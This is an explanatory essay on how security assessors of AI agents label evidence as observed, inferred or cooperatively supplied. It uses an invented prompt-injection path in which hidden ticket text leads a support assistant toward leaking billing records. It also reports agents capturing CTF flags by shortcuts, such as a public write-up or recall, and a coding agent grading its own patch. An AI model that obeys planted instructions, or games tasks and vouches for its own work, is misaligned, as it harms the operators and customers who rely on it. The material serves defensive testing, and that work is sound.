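# Observed, inferred and cooperatively supplied evidence in security assessments of AI systems

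## The three labels and the path they are attached to

Security assessors of an AI system try to find out how an attacker could misuse it and how good the evidence is that the attack would work. They rarely see a whole attack happen. They observe parts of it in tests, infer other parts from how the system is built, and for some parts rely on what the company that runs the system tells them. These three kinds of evidence support different claims and can be wrong in different ways. A written finding that doesn't distinguish them can look much stronger than it is.

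Many of the systems assessed are AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read data and take actions. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of an agent: a model that makes decisions, memory and tools that fetch context, and an interface through which the decisions take effect. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a file reader, a database query or an email sender. Instructions and data both reach the model as text, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

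A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and checking what agents do. It uses "trace" a little more broadly, to include retrieved documents, memory operations and intermediate claims as well.

An attack path is an ordered series of steps by which an attacker could get from a starting position to a harmful result. Each step is one transition, and papers that draw the path as a graph call it an edge. Gandhi and colleagues build such graphs with an extended version of MulVAL, an older tool for computer networks. The tool applies rules to facts about a system. When all of a rule's conditions hold, its conclusion holds too and can serve as a condition of the next rule. If one step is missing, the later steps on that path are therefore no longer supported,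 although the attacker may have another route.

### An invented support assistant

In an invented example, a company's customer-support assistant is an AI agent that reads customers' tickets, looks things up and answers by email. An assessor suspects that an attacker could use it to get billing records out of the company in four steps.

1. An outsider can put text in a support ticket. The assessor filed a ticket from an outside account and saw the text arrive. This step is observed.
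2. The assistant follows instructions hidden in a ticket. On a test copy of the system it did so in 6 of 20 trials, and in 0 of 20 once the assessor had removed the hidden text. This step is observed too.
3. The assistant's account can read billing records. The account's permissions allow it, but nobody has seen the assistant do it. This step is inferred.
4. The assistant's email tool can reach outside addresses. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, says a filter prevents this. The assessor has not tested the filter. The evidence on this step is cooperatively supplied.

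Nobody has tested all four steps end to end in a single run. The attacker here is weak, with no access to the company's machines or the model, and can only write something that the assistant will later read. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes almost the same attacker targeting an assistant that triages security alerts, so the set-up is not unusual.

### What the labels mean

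A step is *observed* when the assessor saw it happen in a test or in a record they collected. It is *inferred* when the assessor concluded it from code, configuration, permissions or architecture without seeing it happen. It is *cooperatively supplied* when the assessor relied on what a developer, operator, vendor or the assessed system itself provided.

The label gives the type of evidence but doesn't show whether that evidence supports the attack. In the support assistant, the cooperatively supplied evidence on step 4 counts against the attack, because the path ends there if the operator is right about the filter. A reader who skims the four labelled steps could easily take the fourth label to mean that the operator has admitted the leak, so the record has to give the content of the operator's statement next to the label.

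The three labels do not rank evidence by quality. A clear permission setting may be better evidence than a single odd test run, and an operator who sends raw logs may know more about the live system than an assessor who has tested only a copy.

No published standard or paper appears to use exactly these three labels, so they are best treated as a working scheme. Several related schemes exist, and comparing them with this one helps show what it is for. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorts claims by their source. Level A is primary evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable secondary reporting that attributes the claim. Level C covers unverified synthesis, inference, and wording found only in an AI-generated answer. This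 ranking suits someone writing the history of an incident from documents. It would give an odd result for the support assistant, because the operator's word about the filter would probably rank highest and the assessor's own reading of the permissions lowest.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* sorts in the other direction, by what somebody did to get the evidence. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which analyses the code of agents, separates four levels:

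- source-level evidence, which establishes that a construction exists in a fixed copy of the code;
- stub evidence, which establishes what call or argument a controlled input produces;
- isolated execution, which establishes that the outside effect really occurs in a controlled environment;
- paired attack and defence runs, which test whether a protection holds the behaviour back.

The paper warns that the levels "are not interchangeable", and accordingly does not present its own inventory of 344 operations as a set of confirmed vulnerabilities. But the levels don't show who vouches for the result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has seven categories, from empirical and comparative to formal and mechanistic. It also divides evidence mainly by method, and groups tests and direct observation together under "empirical". *Compositional Threat Analysis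 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is the closest in what it labels, because it assigns evidence levels from A to D to the individual edges of an attack path.

The labels let an assessor keep suspected steps in the drawing without presenting them as observed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) instead excludes inference from its graphs of intrusions into cloud systems, requiring an observed field behind every node and edge. For example, an edge for one identity taking on the role of another appears only where the identity tool returned an explicit chain of roles, "never by inference from naming conventions". This rule suits a graph meant to show what happened in a past intrusion, but an assessor has to ask what could happen. Under the same rule, steps 3 and 4 of the support assistant's path would disappear from the drawing, leaving a prompt injection that leads nowhere.

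### How someone knows, and who vouches

"Observed" and "inferred" mainly describe how somebody came to know something, whether by seeing it happen or by working it out. "Cooperatively supplied" describes whose word the reader is taking for it. This makes the scheme slightly untidy, because a piece of evidence can be both observed and cooperatively supplied.

An operator's log is the standard case. Suppose the operator supports its claim about the filter with a mail log that lists refused messages to outside addresses. The log records something that happened, so it is an observation, but the operator made it, not the assessor. The assessor did not see the mail server refuse anything, and did not choose what went into the log or which part the operator handed over.

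Suppose instead that one of the operator's engineers read the filter's rules and concluded that outside addresses are blocked. The operator has then made a reasonable inference, but it could be wrong in all the same ways as the assessor's own reading of a configuration. Or a manager may have repeated a claim from the vendor's brochure. All of these would be labelled "cooperatively supplied", but they are not equally strong evidence.

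| How someone knows | The assessor vouches | The operator vouches |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it happen | 6 of 20 trials on the test copy (step 2) | A mail log of refused messages |
| Worked it out | A reading of the account's permissions (step 3) | An engineer's reading of the filter's rules |
| Gives no basis | (does not belong in a finding) | "A filter prevents this" (step 4 as it stands) |

When material comes from another party, a good record labels it "cooperatively supplied" and includes a note on how that party knows it. If the operator gives no basis, the record should include that too.

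The mixture can also run the other way, with the assessor reasoning from premises that someone else supplied. For the attack graphs in *ATAG*, the first module takes a description of the application and derives from it which agents exist, how they connect and which of them face the outside world. Everything after that follows by rule. If the operator wrote the description and forgot a tool, the reasoning will be valid but the graph will be wrong. The same could happen in step 3. An assessor who reads the permissions in the system's own settings is making an inference from material that the assessor collected. If the permissions come from the operator's spreadsheet instead, the same inference is less well supported. The useful entry is then something like "inferred by the assessor, from permissions exported by the operator", which is clumsy but records both who made the inference and who supplied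 its premises.

### The same separation in agent traces

Wang and colleagues arrive at a similar separation from a different starting point. They represent one run of an agent as a graph. The nodes are artifacts (a document, a tool's output, a final answer) and events (a tool call, a memory read), and the edges are typed relations between them, for instance that a call used a document or that a passage supports a claim. Each edge carries an attribute for its origin. An *instrumented* edge comes from the software that runs the agent. An *inferred* edge comes from a model or a human annotator who judged the run afterwards. A *declared* edge is the agent's report about itself, such as a citation it generated. The survey treats declared edges as the weakest, because an agent can cite a passage that does not support the claim. (There is also a fourth value, *derived*, which the survey reserves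 for edges that someone computes from the graph.)

A separate attribute, trace assurance, describes how well the record is protected against later changes. A trace may be merely logged, or it may be tamper-evident or attested, which gives it some protection. Origin and assurance vary independently. For example, a runtime may emit an edge automatically, which is the best origin available, but write it to a file that anyone at the company can edit.

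Applied to step 2 of the example, the scheme separates the assistant's behaviour from its cause, while the label "observed" covers both. The trace of a successful trial contains an entry for the assistant reading the ticket and a later entry for the assistant carrying out the instructions in the hidden text. Both entries are instrumented, but neither establishes that the text *caused* the action. The survey deliberately has no edge for one event coming after another, and it counts dependence as inferred because establishing it takes a replay, an ablation (removing one ingredient and running again) or a comparable method. The 20 trials without the hidden text are an ablation of this kind. In the survey's vocabulary, then, the assessor observed the behaviour and inferred the cause, despite watching all 40 runs. It seems reasonable to keep calling step 2 observed as long as the record includes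 the comparison runs, because the claim that the assistant "follows instructions" depends on them.

If the assistant had written that it acted because the ticket told it to, the edge would be declared. The survey treats a stated rationale as another artifact the model produced, not as an observation of the computation behind the output. In the three-label scheme, the explanation would be cooperatively supplied, with the assessed system as the cooperating party.

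The vocabularies do not always match. "Inferred" in the survey means a judgement about a run that took place, whereas step 3 is inferred in the sense that no run has taken place. "Instrumented" covers any log from the runtime, whoever owns the runtime, so the operator's log would be both instrumented and cooperatively supplied. The survey notes that a trace with no protection against modification is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems it reviews report no tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. That finding is somewhat weakened because the survey's authors did the coding themselves without an independent second coder, and a system may have protections that its description omits. Still, an assessor who receives an agent's trace from an operator should probably assume it is an ordinary, editable log until somebody demonstrates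 otherwise.

### Examine, interview, test

Conventional security work has long used a related division. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to checking whether an organisation's safeguards work. The 2014 edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, divides assessment methods into examine, interview and test. The fifth revision (NIST, 2022) replaced it and keeps the three methods.

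The 2014 edition illustrates them with backups. To check whether an organisation actually makes backups, an assessor can examine the contingency plan and the backup logs, interview the staff responsible, and test the backup process.

Testing is the closest match to an observed step. NIST's *Test* means exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour, as the assessor did with the 40 tickets. Interviewing is close to cooperatively supplied evidence, and the operator could have made the remark about the filter in an interview.

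NIST's *examine* method does not match any single label. It includes both "observing" and "analyzing", so it covers watching a process run and reasoning about a configuration file, which the three labels keep apart. It also covers reviewing the backup logs, which are usually the organisation's own. The 2014 guide tells organisations to collect artifacts for the assessors before the work starts, including policies, designs, records and earlier assessment results. An examination could therefore consist entirely of supplied material and still be correctly classified as an examination, because the methods, in the guide's words, "define the nature of the assessor actions" and do not record where the material came from.

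The NIST guide gives each method separate values for depth and coverage (basic, focused or comprehensive), so it grades rigour separately from method. An interview can be comprehensive, for example, and a test can be basic. The three labels have no such scale. "Observed" applies equally to one trial and to 20, so the counts have to be reported with it. More rigour still does not turn one method into another, and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) makes it a principle that a procedure must be able to produce the kind of evidence its claim needs.

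In the current definitions, examining is a way to "obtain evidence", while an interview, as NIST defines it, may "lead to the location of evidence". On that reading, the operator's sentence about the filter in step 4 is mainly a pointer. From it, the assessor learns that there are filter rules to read, and that it would be worth sending a message from the test copy to an outside address if the copy has the same filter. The assessor has done neither, so for now they have only the operator's sentence on step 4.

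## What one direct observation establishes

If an assessor sees the support assistant carry out a hidden instruction in a single trial, that establishes that it can happen, even if later attempts fail. Measuring how often it happens requires repeated trials. The observation is also specific to the version and configuration of the system tested and to the conditions of that test.

An AI agent has more of these conditions than an ordinary program. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that turns existing tests of agents' usefulness into tests of prompt injection. The toolkit files each result under a key computed from, among other things, the injected text and its position, the defence in use, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the limit on steps and a fingerprint of every model that could change the outcome. If any of these changes,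 the toolkit makes a new record instead of reusing the old one. An assessor could use this list for step 2. If the operator later rewrites the system prompt, the 6 successes in 20 trials remain true of the old configuration, but applying them to the new one requires inferring that the rewrite made no difference.

The event also needs a precise description. Wang, Xiang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent requests the malicious tool call with the right arguments, whether or not the call then runs. This is a reasonable measure of the model's behaviour, but a permission check might still have stopped the call. The arrival of hostile text also doesn't establish that the model acted on it. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which covers 14,560 runs of one agent, hostile text reached the model in 21.6% of runs without the trace meeting the criterion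 for even a partial success. Two different judges scored the runs and reported similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3% of runs) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). A description such as "the assistant was influenced" will probably lead to the same disagreement, whereas "the assistant added the requested line to the ticket's internal notes" leaves much less room for it.

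### The right result by another route

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a target system, and a competitor proves a break-in by submitting it. The submitted flag is easily mistaken for a direct observation of the break-in that was supposed to produce it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked how reliable this proof is when the competitor is an AI agent. They ran six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, on 240 challenges from four public collections. The models recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

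Their method rebuilds each attempt from its trace.

1. The agent consists of a planner and several helpers, so the researchers merge their records into one sequence in time order. Each entry pairs an action with what the agent saw in return.
2. An AI judge labels each entry with a phase of the attack, from gathering information to exploiting a weakness and beyond, and with a technique.
3. The researchers read directly from the trace where the flag first appears, and whether it came from the target, from an outside source or from the agent's own reasoning.
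4. The judge looks for the *exploitation act*, the first step that genuinely exploits the target.
5. The order of events then gives the verdict. If the flag came from the target after an exploitation act, the attempt is a *genuine solve*. If it came from the target and no exploitation act preceded it, the attempt is an *undemonstrated exploit*.

People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in the agent's reasoning and accepted 115 as derived, meaning the agent had worked out the answer without a supporting observation from the target. With the Claude judge's readings, the 1,056 flags divide as follows.

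| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the target, after an exploitation act (genuine solve) | 770 | 72.9% |
| From the target, with no exploitation act (undemonstrated exploit) | 151 | 14.3% |
| Worked out in its reasoning, as a human reviewer confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled from training or looked up elsewhere | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

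Ordinary scoring would treat every captured flag as the same success, whether or not an attack was observed. When Milner and colleagues credited only flags with an observed attack, the models' scores fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. The share of flags with neither an observed attack nor a confirmed derivation ranged from 8.6% in one collection to 31.0% in another, so the size of the error depends a lot on the challenges.

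Two of the runs show that an agent can produce a correct flag without breaking into the target, or even interacting with it. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target because the address did not resolve, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and found a write-up that contained the flag. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was meant to run, remarked that the challenge was well known, and produced the flag from its reasoning.

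The verdicts are partly inferred, because an AI judge decides whether a step counts as exploitation. To check them, security researchers re-judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts or the events that decided them. They agreed with the method on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. That is good agreement, but the second rate is rough, because the two percentages fit a sample with only 15 or 30 undemonstrated exploits, which means two or four disagreements. "Undemonstrated" means only that the trace contains no exploit. Milner and colleagues concede that on very easy challenges, even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

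There seems to be no quick alternative to reading the sequence. A simple detector that checked only the command that first produced the flag raised an alarm on 28.2% of the flags with an observed attack behind them and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command can be honest analysis in one run and the discovery of an exposed answer in another, depending on what came before it.

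In the support assistant's case, a billing record in an outsider's mailbox would be alarming but would not establish the four-step path, because an employee might have attached the record by mistake. To call the path observed, the assessor must observe the intermediate events in order.

### The control run

The 20 trials without the hidden text were control runs, meaning they repeated the test with only the suspected cause removed.

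1. Before starting, the assessor writes down what will count as following the hidden instruction.
2. The assessor files the ticket with the hidden text, lets the assistant handle it and records the outcome.
3. The assessor resets the test copy and files the same ticket without the hidden text, keeping the same model, tools, settings and surrounding records.
4. The assessor applies the same written criterion to both sets of runs, and checks in each trace that the assistant actually opened the ticket.

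Without the control runs, some of the 6 successes could have been things the assistant does anyway.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long documents and also measured how often the attacker's goal came about with no attack. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, approved a questionable code change in 13% of clean cases and 34% of cases under the simplest attack. An assessor who had run only the attacked cases would have attributed all 34% to the attack, although a good part of those approvals would probably have happened without it. Other tasks had lower baselines, down to 0% for email summaries with the same model, but an assessor could not have known which tasks these were without running the control.

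*MetaPI* includes the control in every test. The toolkit runs each task once with no injected text, under the same defence, and excludes any attack whose success criterion the clean run already meets. It separately records as "not delivered" any run in which the agent took a different route and never reached the injected text. Step 4 above serves the same purpose. A trial in which the assistant never opened the ticket is a failed delivery and gives no evidence that the assistant resisted.

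One pair of runs can still mislead, because agents vary from run to run. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents in a simulated web, compares 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked runs with the same task and random seed. In 29.1% of pairs, the clean run went well and the attacked run went badly. In 5.5%, the reverse happened. It is hard to see why an attack would help the agent, and the paper treats these reversals as a measure of ordinary variation, which presumably also explains some of the 29.1%. The assessor's 20 control runs protect against this variation far better than a single one would.

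It also matters which outcome the assessor compares, because an assistant could answer the customer properly while a successful attack made it do something else in the background. On a set of 60 cases in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), attacks reduced the share of tasks that the agent fully completed from 50.0% to 31.7%. Yet 8 of the 23 successful attacks came in runs where the agent also fully completed the original task.

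Removing the hidden text shows that the text mattered, but not which feature of it did. Any oddly formatted block in a ticket might have triggered the same behavior. A stricter control replaces the instruction with a harmless block of the same length in the same place. *AgentSentry* (2026) applies a related idea to single steps of a run. When a tool's result reaches the agent, the method re-executes the next decision several times, with the original result and with a cleaned version, and blocks any real effects. If the suspicious action appears with the original and disappears with the cleaned version, the removed content probably caused it. This takes less computation than repeating whole runs, and the two versions are less likely to diverge for unrelated reasons.

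### Success signals that the target can write

Testers usually judge whether an attack worked from the target's response. If an attacker controls part of that response, a tester's failed attack can look successful. This benefits the attacker when a security team prioritizes confirmed findings, because false confirmations delay work on real ones.

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) examines this problem in an automated pipeline for testing web interfaces. The pipeline generates suspected flaws, has AI models judge them, tries to confirm them by fixed rules, and measures the results. It presents findings confirmed by a rule to the analyst as "confirmed by observation" and models' judgements as opinions. The study uses 457 distinct instances from live scans of five families of applications, all made deliberately vulnerable for teaching.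 Most of the analyses use a sample of 200, and the pipeline's rules confirmed 39 findings.

Fujiyama and Shamim then tried to forge confirmations, and succeeded against 9 of the pipeline's 15 confirmation mechanisms. A mechanism's complexity made no difference. All 9 read data that the attacker could write and checked it for something the attacker could know in advance. The other 6 relied on a secret value that the tester had generated for that run, on a signal that arrived at the tester's own server, or on a separate request that read the changed data back. To test whether this distinction held beyond these 15 mechanisms, the researchers predicted the outcome for 16 more before attacking them. Under their original definition of the attacker, 13 of the 16 predictions held. They widened the definition after one wrong prediction, and all 16 held under the wider definition.

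The fixed rule was easier to fool than the AI judges. It gave a false confirmation once the attacker controlled about 2% of the response, compared with a median of 50% for eight AI judges, three of which were barely affected. A panel of six judges, deciding by majority, accepted forged evidence only 6% of the time, but it also confirmed only 55% of the findings that the pipeline had labelled positive. The rules confirmed all of those findings but accepted 97% of the forgeries. When either the rules or the panel could confirm a finding, 99% of forgeries succeeded.

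This comparison is biased in favour of the rules, because the rules produced the labels and people have not yet labelled the findings independently. The eight judges were also fairly small open-weight models, so the results may not hold for the large commercial models that a security team might use.

The proposed mitigation moves the deciding evidence to a place where the attacker can't write. The pipeline confirms a finding only if one of the protected mechanisms fires, or if at least two of the others agree. On 1,932 manipulated responses with no genuine finding behind them, forged confirmations fell from 97% to 0%. But the pipeline now confirmed only 18% of the 39 findings, because each had triggered a single mechanism and so had no corroboration. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore add a third verdict, *escalate*, which sends such a finding to a person along with the test that would resolve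 it. With this verdict, the pipeline missed none of the 39 and still accepted no forgeries.

This policy gives the analyst more work. It escalated 97% of the manipulated evidence and none of the clean negatives, but it also has to escalate the 82% of the 39 findings that it no longer confirms. The 0% applies only to the manipulations that the researchers tried, and the "two of the others" route still reads data the attacker can write. The 0% also holds only if the attacker is a third party. If the scanned system itself is hostile, it receives the secret value as part of the test and can send it back on purpose.

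Step 2 depends on how the assessor counted the 6 successes. If they relied on the assistant's reply to the ticket ("I have done as you asked"), their evidence of success came from the system they were assessing. Such messages can change a verdict even when the actions stay the same. In *AdvSim2Real*, among the pairs of runs where the verdict went from good to bad under attack, 13.4% had exactly the same actions in both runs and differed only in the agent's final message. The assessor would get a more reliable count by reading the ticket's notes field directly, through their own access to the test copy.

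### Evidence from the workflow that gains by it

A milder form of the same weakness arises without an attacker when a system produces the evidence for its own work. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, considers the risk greatest where evidence is "generated or selected by the same workflow that benefits from the conclusion". The standard example is a coding agent that finds a vulnerability, writes a patch, writes tests for the patch and reports that the tests pass. Anyone can observe the tests passing, but this doesn't establish that the vulnerability is gone. The tests exercise only the behaviour the agent thought of, which may be a symptom rather than the underlying flaw.

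Dykstra proposes separating the evidence from the work, so that whatever evaluates a claim is as independent as possible of whatever produced it. An organisation might check the patch against an older test suite that the agent could not edit, deny the agent access to the logging settings and approval rules, or have a separately managed team try to break the result. A second model with the same prompts, tools and data adds little, because it is likely to miss the same problems as the first. Dykstra makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how much this separation helps.

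Some benchmarks already work this way. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), where agents configure software for deployment, the grader collects only the files that the task asked for, destroys the agent's environment, rebuilds everything in a fresh one and runs checks that the agent never saw. A setup that worked only because of an unrecorded change would fail these checks. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) evaluates tests that agents write without seeing the code the tests will run on. The evaluator runs each test on a correct implementation, then runs the passing tests on deliberately broken variants to see whether they detect the faults.

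The same caution applies when the tester is an AI agent. If the agent attacks the support assistant, decides that the attack worked and writes the finding, its account still needs to be checked. The assessor can repeat the attack from the recorded ticket in a freshly reset copy and read the outcome without the agent's help.

### Canaries

A canary is a unique, harmless marker that the assessor plants in one place and looks for in another. Finding it there shows that data has moved. Because the marker is random and new for each run, it could not have been guessed, memorized in training or found in a public write-up, which rules out several of the alternative routes in the capture-the-flag study. The per-run secrets in Fujiyama and Shamim's pipeline work on the same principle.

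Placing the marker takes some thought. The obvious choice for step 2 is to put it in the hidden text and ask the assistant to repeat it. But then the control run would contain no marker at all, and its result would be 0 of 20 whatever the assistant did. The marker has to be present in both conditions, with only the instruction removed. A workable test runs like this:

1. The assessor generates a new random string for each of the 40 runs and searches the test copy to make sure that it occurs nowhere else.
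2. The assessor puts the string in a dummy help article that the assistant can read while handling tickets.
3. In 20 runs the ticket contains hidden text that asks the assistant to copy the article's reference line into the ticket's internal notes. In the other 20 the ticket is the same without the hidden text.
4. After each run the assessor reads the notes field through their own account and searches for that run's string.
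5. The assessor checks the trace for the entries in between: the assistant opened the ticket, read the article and wrote the note.

If the assessor measured step 2 in this way, "6 of 20" means that the right string appeared in the notes in 6 of the 20 runs with the instruction, and "0 of 20" means that it appeared in none of the runs without the instruction. The canary establishes that the content moved from the article to the notes, the control links that movement to the hidden text, and the trace shows the route. Because each run has its own string, an entry left over from an earlier run can't be mistaken for a new success.

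A canary's absence is weaker evidence than its arrival, because the assistant might have summarised the article and dropped the string, or altered it on the way. Wang, Xiang and colleagues similarly note that exact matching can miss leaks in email text when the agent has paraphrased or reformatted the sensitive content. The assessor may also have searched in the wrong place. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which uses planted fake credentials to detect leaks by agents, does not cover credentials inside the structured arguments of tool calls, but calls them an important extension. For the support assistant, the assessor should therefore search the arguments of every tool call as well as the visible text.

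The test establishes nothing about billing records or outside email. A canary in a dummy billing record would provide evidence about step 3, and a canary that reached a mailbox the assessor controls outside the company would provide evidence about step 4, but the assessor has run neither test.

### What the record leaves out

An observation in a trace is only as complete as the trace. The recording software may log tool calls but not what the tools did, or it may cut long results short. It may also miss a process that the agent started and left running. An assessor who sets up the recording can at least find out what it covers, which is harder with logs that an operator hands over.

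The success criterion also leaves out some relevant outcomes. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) judges attacks by their visible effects, such as tool records, program output and changed files. The paper acknowledges that this can overlook near misses and partial harm that don't meet the predefined condition. In some of the other 14 trials in step 2, the assistant may have ignored the hidden text, while in others it may have tried to obey but used the wrong field. Both would count as failed attacks, but the second kind suggests that a slightly different instruction would have worked.

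An incomplete record can also make an attack look more successful than it was. Suppose the trace of one trial stops after the assistant requests to write the note but before the tool responds. The assessor has observed the request, but can only infer whether the note was saved, unless they also checked the notes field.

### From the test copy to the deployed system

All 40 runs took place on a test copy, to keep hidden instructions out of a live queue of real customers. The runs therefore show how the copy behaved, and applying that result to the live assistant takes a further inference.

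*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* notes that its sandbox differs from production in available tools, outside connections, permissions and system policies. It gives these differences as reasons for caution but does not measure how much they change the results. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a survey of such environments, lists overstating how well results transfer to reality as the characteristic failure of simulations. For agent sandboxes, it lists the removal of an action's physical, legal, identity, privacy and security consequences.

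The 6 successes overstate the risk if the live assistant sits behind a filter that strips hidden text from tickets, and understate it if the copy lacks a tool that makes the live assistant easier to misdirect. A live ticket queue is also longer and messier than a test one. Liu and colleagues found that a defended model followed the injected text in 100% of their long synthetic papers under one of the attacks, although attack success rates against it were close to 0% on existing benchmarks, which mostly use short inputs.

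An assessor can narrow the gap by comparing the two systems item by item: the model and its version, the system prompt, the list of tools, the permissions, the input and output filters, and the kind of data the assistant sees. The assessor can read some of these in the live settings and may have to ask the operator about others. The comparison also goes out of date. Dykstra lists dependency updates and changes to the model, prompt, configuration or policy among the events that can invalidate earlier evidence, and proposes measuring how quickly an organisation notices that its evidence is no longer valid.

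The most direct check would be to repeat step 2 on the live assistant with the operator's consent, using a harmless instruction and a canary in a dummy article. If the canary arrived even once, that would establish that the live system can behave the same way. But at a rate near 6 in 20, a single ticket would probably fail, so the assessor would have to file several before the canary's absence meant much.

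## Repeated trials and attacks that fail

The assessor filed the same ticket 20 times, and the assistant followed the hidden instruction in 6 of those runs. A language model produces text in small pieces and usually picks each piece at random from several likely candidates, so two runs on the same input can diverge after a few words. The difference can grow in an agent, because an early choice may lead to a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

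The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, warns in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), newer models still varied when drawing yes-or-no conclusions from identical statistical samples. Two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% of the time for the steadiest of three commercial models and 20% of the time for the least steady. The task was financial analysis, so these percentages are weak evidence about prompt injection, but they make it hard to treat a single run as representative of a system's behaviour.

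### The interval around 6 in 20

The measured rate is 30%, but another 20 trials could easily give 4 successes or 9. A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the count. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

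For p = 0.3 and n = 20, the centre is 33.2% and the half-width is 18.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a similar interval, 10% to 50%. But when there are no successes, which is when an assessor most needs an interval, the shortcut gives one of zero width.

How much the interval's width matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If tickets succeed or fail independently, an attacker who can file ten would succeed at least once about 80% of the time if the true rate is 15%, and almost always if it is 52%. The attack works in either case, so 200 more trials would probably be a poor use of the assessor's time. The difference between 15% and 52% matters a lot more if the operator closes an account after one suspicious ticket.

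Fisher's exact test compares these results with the control runs. It assumes that the hidden text made no difference, so the 6 successes were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance that all 6 would land in the 20 runs with hidden text is then 38,760 in 3,838,380, or about 1%. Adding the equally extreme case where all 6 land in the control runs gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. This is decent evidence that the text mattered, but it does not mean there is a 2% probability that the text was irrelevant. The result is also somewhat sensitive to the number of successes, since 4 instead of 6 would have given a p-value of about 0.11.

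These calculations concern one ticket. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation between tasks, some of which are harder than others, from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. Repeating a task reduces only the uncertainty from inconsistency. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluations, puts this in a formula for the average score over N problems with R runs each:

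variance = (σ² + w/R) / N

Here σ² is the spread of the true success rates between problems and w is the average run-to-run variance. The assessor used one ticket, so N is 1, and no number of repeats reduces σ². Twenty differently worded tickets tried once each would be better evidence about hidden instructions in tickets generally than one ticket tried 20 times. The repeats are the right design for testing whether this particular ticket works.

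### What 0 in 20 leaves open

Suppose the operator rewrites the system prompt, and the assessor repeats the test and sees no successes in 20 trials. The assessor can't conclude from this that the attack no longer works, because an attack with a true success rate of 10% would still fail in all 20 trials 12% of the time.

The usual way to state a clean result is as an upper bound, meaning the highest rate that the result hasn't made implausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

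upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 0 successes in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on an attack's success rate is about 14%. After 0 in 300, it is about 1%. For larger samples, 3/n approximates the bound, where n is the number of trials. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that laboratories already have the data they need to publish such a bound.

The formula assumes the trials are independent and each has the same chance of success. It also applies only to the attacks the assessor ran. All three conditions can fail in ordinary testing, which usually makes a clean result look better than it is.

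### Attempts that resemble one another

The system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic's safety report on that model, shows how uneven the chances of success can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. It succeeded in 7.03% of all attempts, and at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same 7% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40.

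In a browser test from the same report, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards resisted every attack in 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts in each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts. The second figure is safer to quote because ten attempts in one scenario are likely to fail for the same reason. One attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the same 1,290 attempts, which is too small a difference to separate the two models.

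Kaur gives a standard correction for tests built from families of similar prompts. With m prompts in each family and a correlation ρ between outcomes within a family, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. An assessor who reaches 300 trials by writing 30 hidden instructions and rephrasing each ten times has, at a modest correlation of 0.1, the equivalent of about 158 independent trials. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the reported interval.

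### An attacker who adapts

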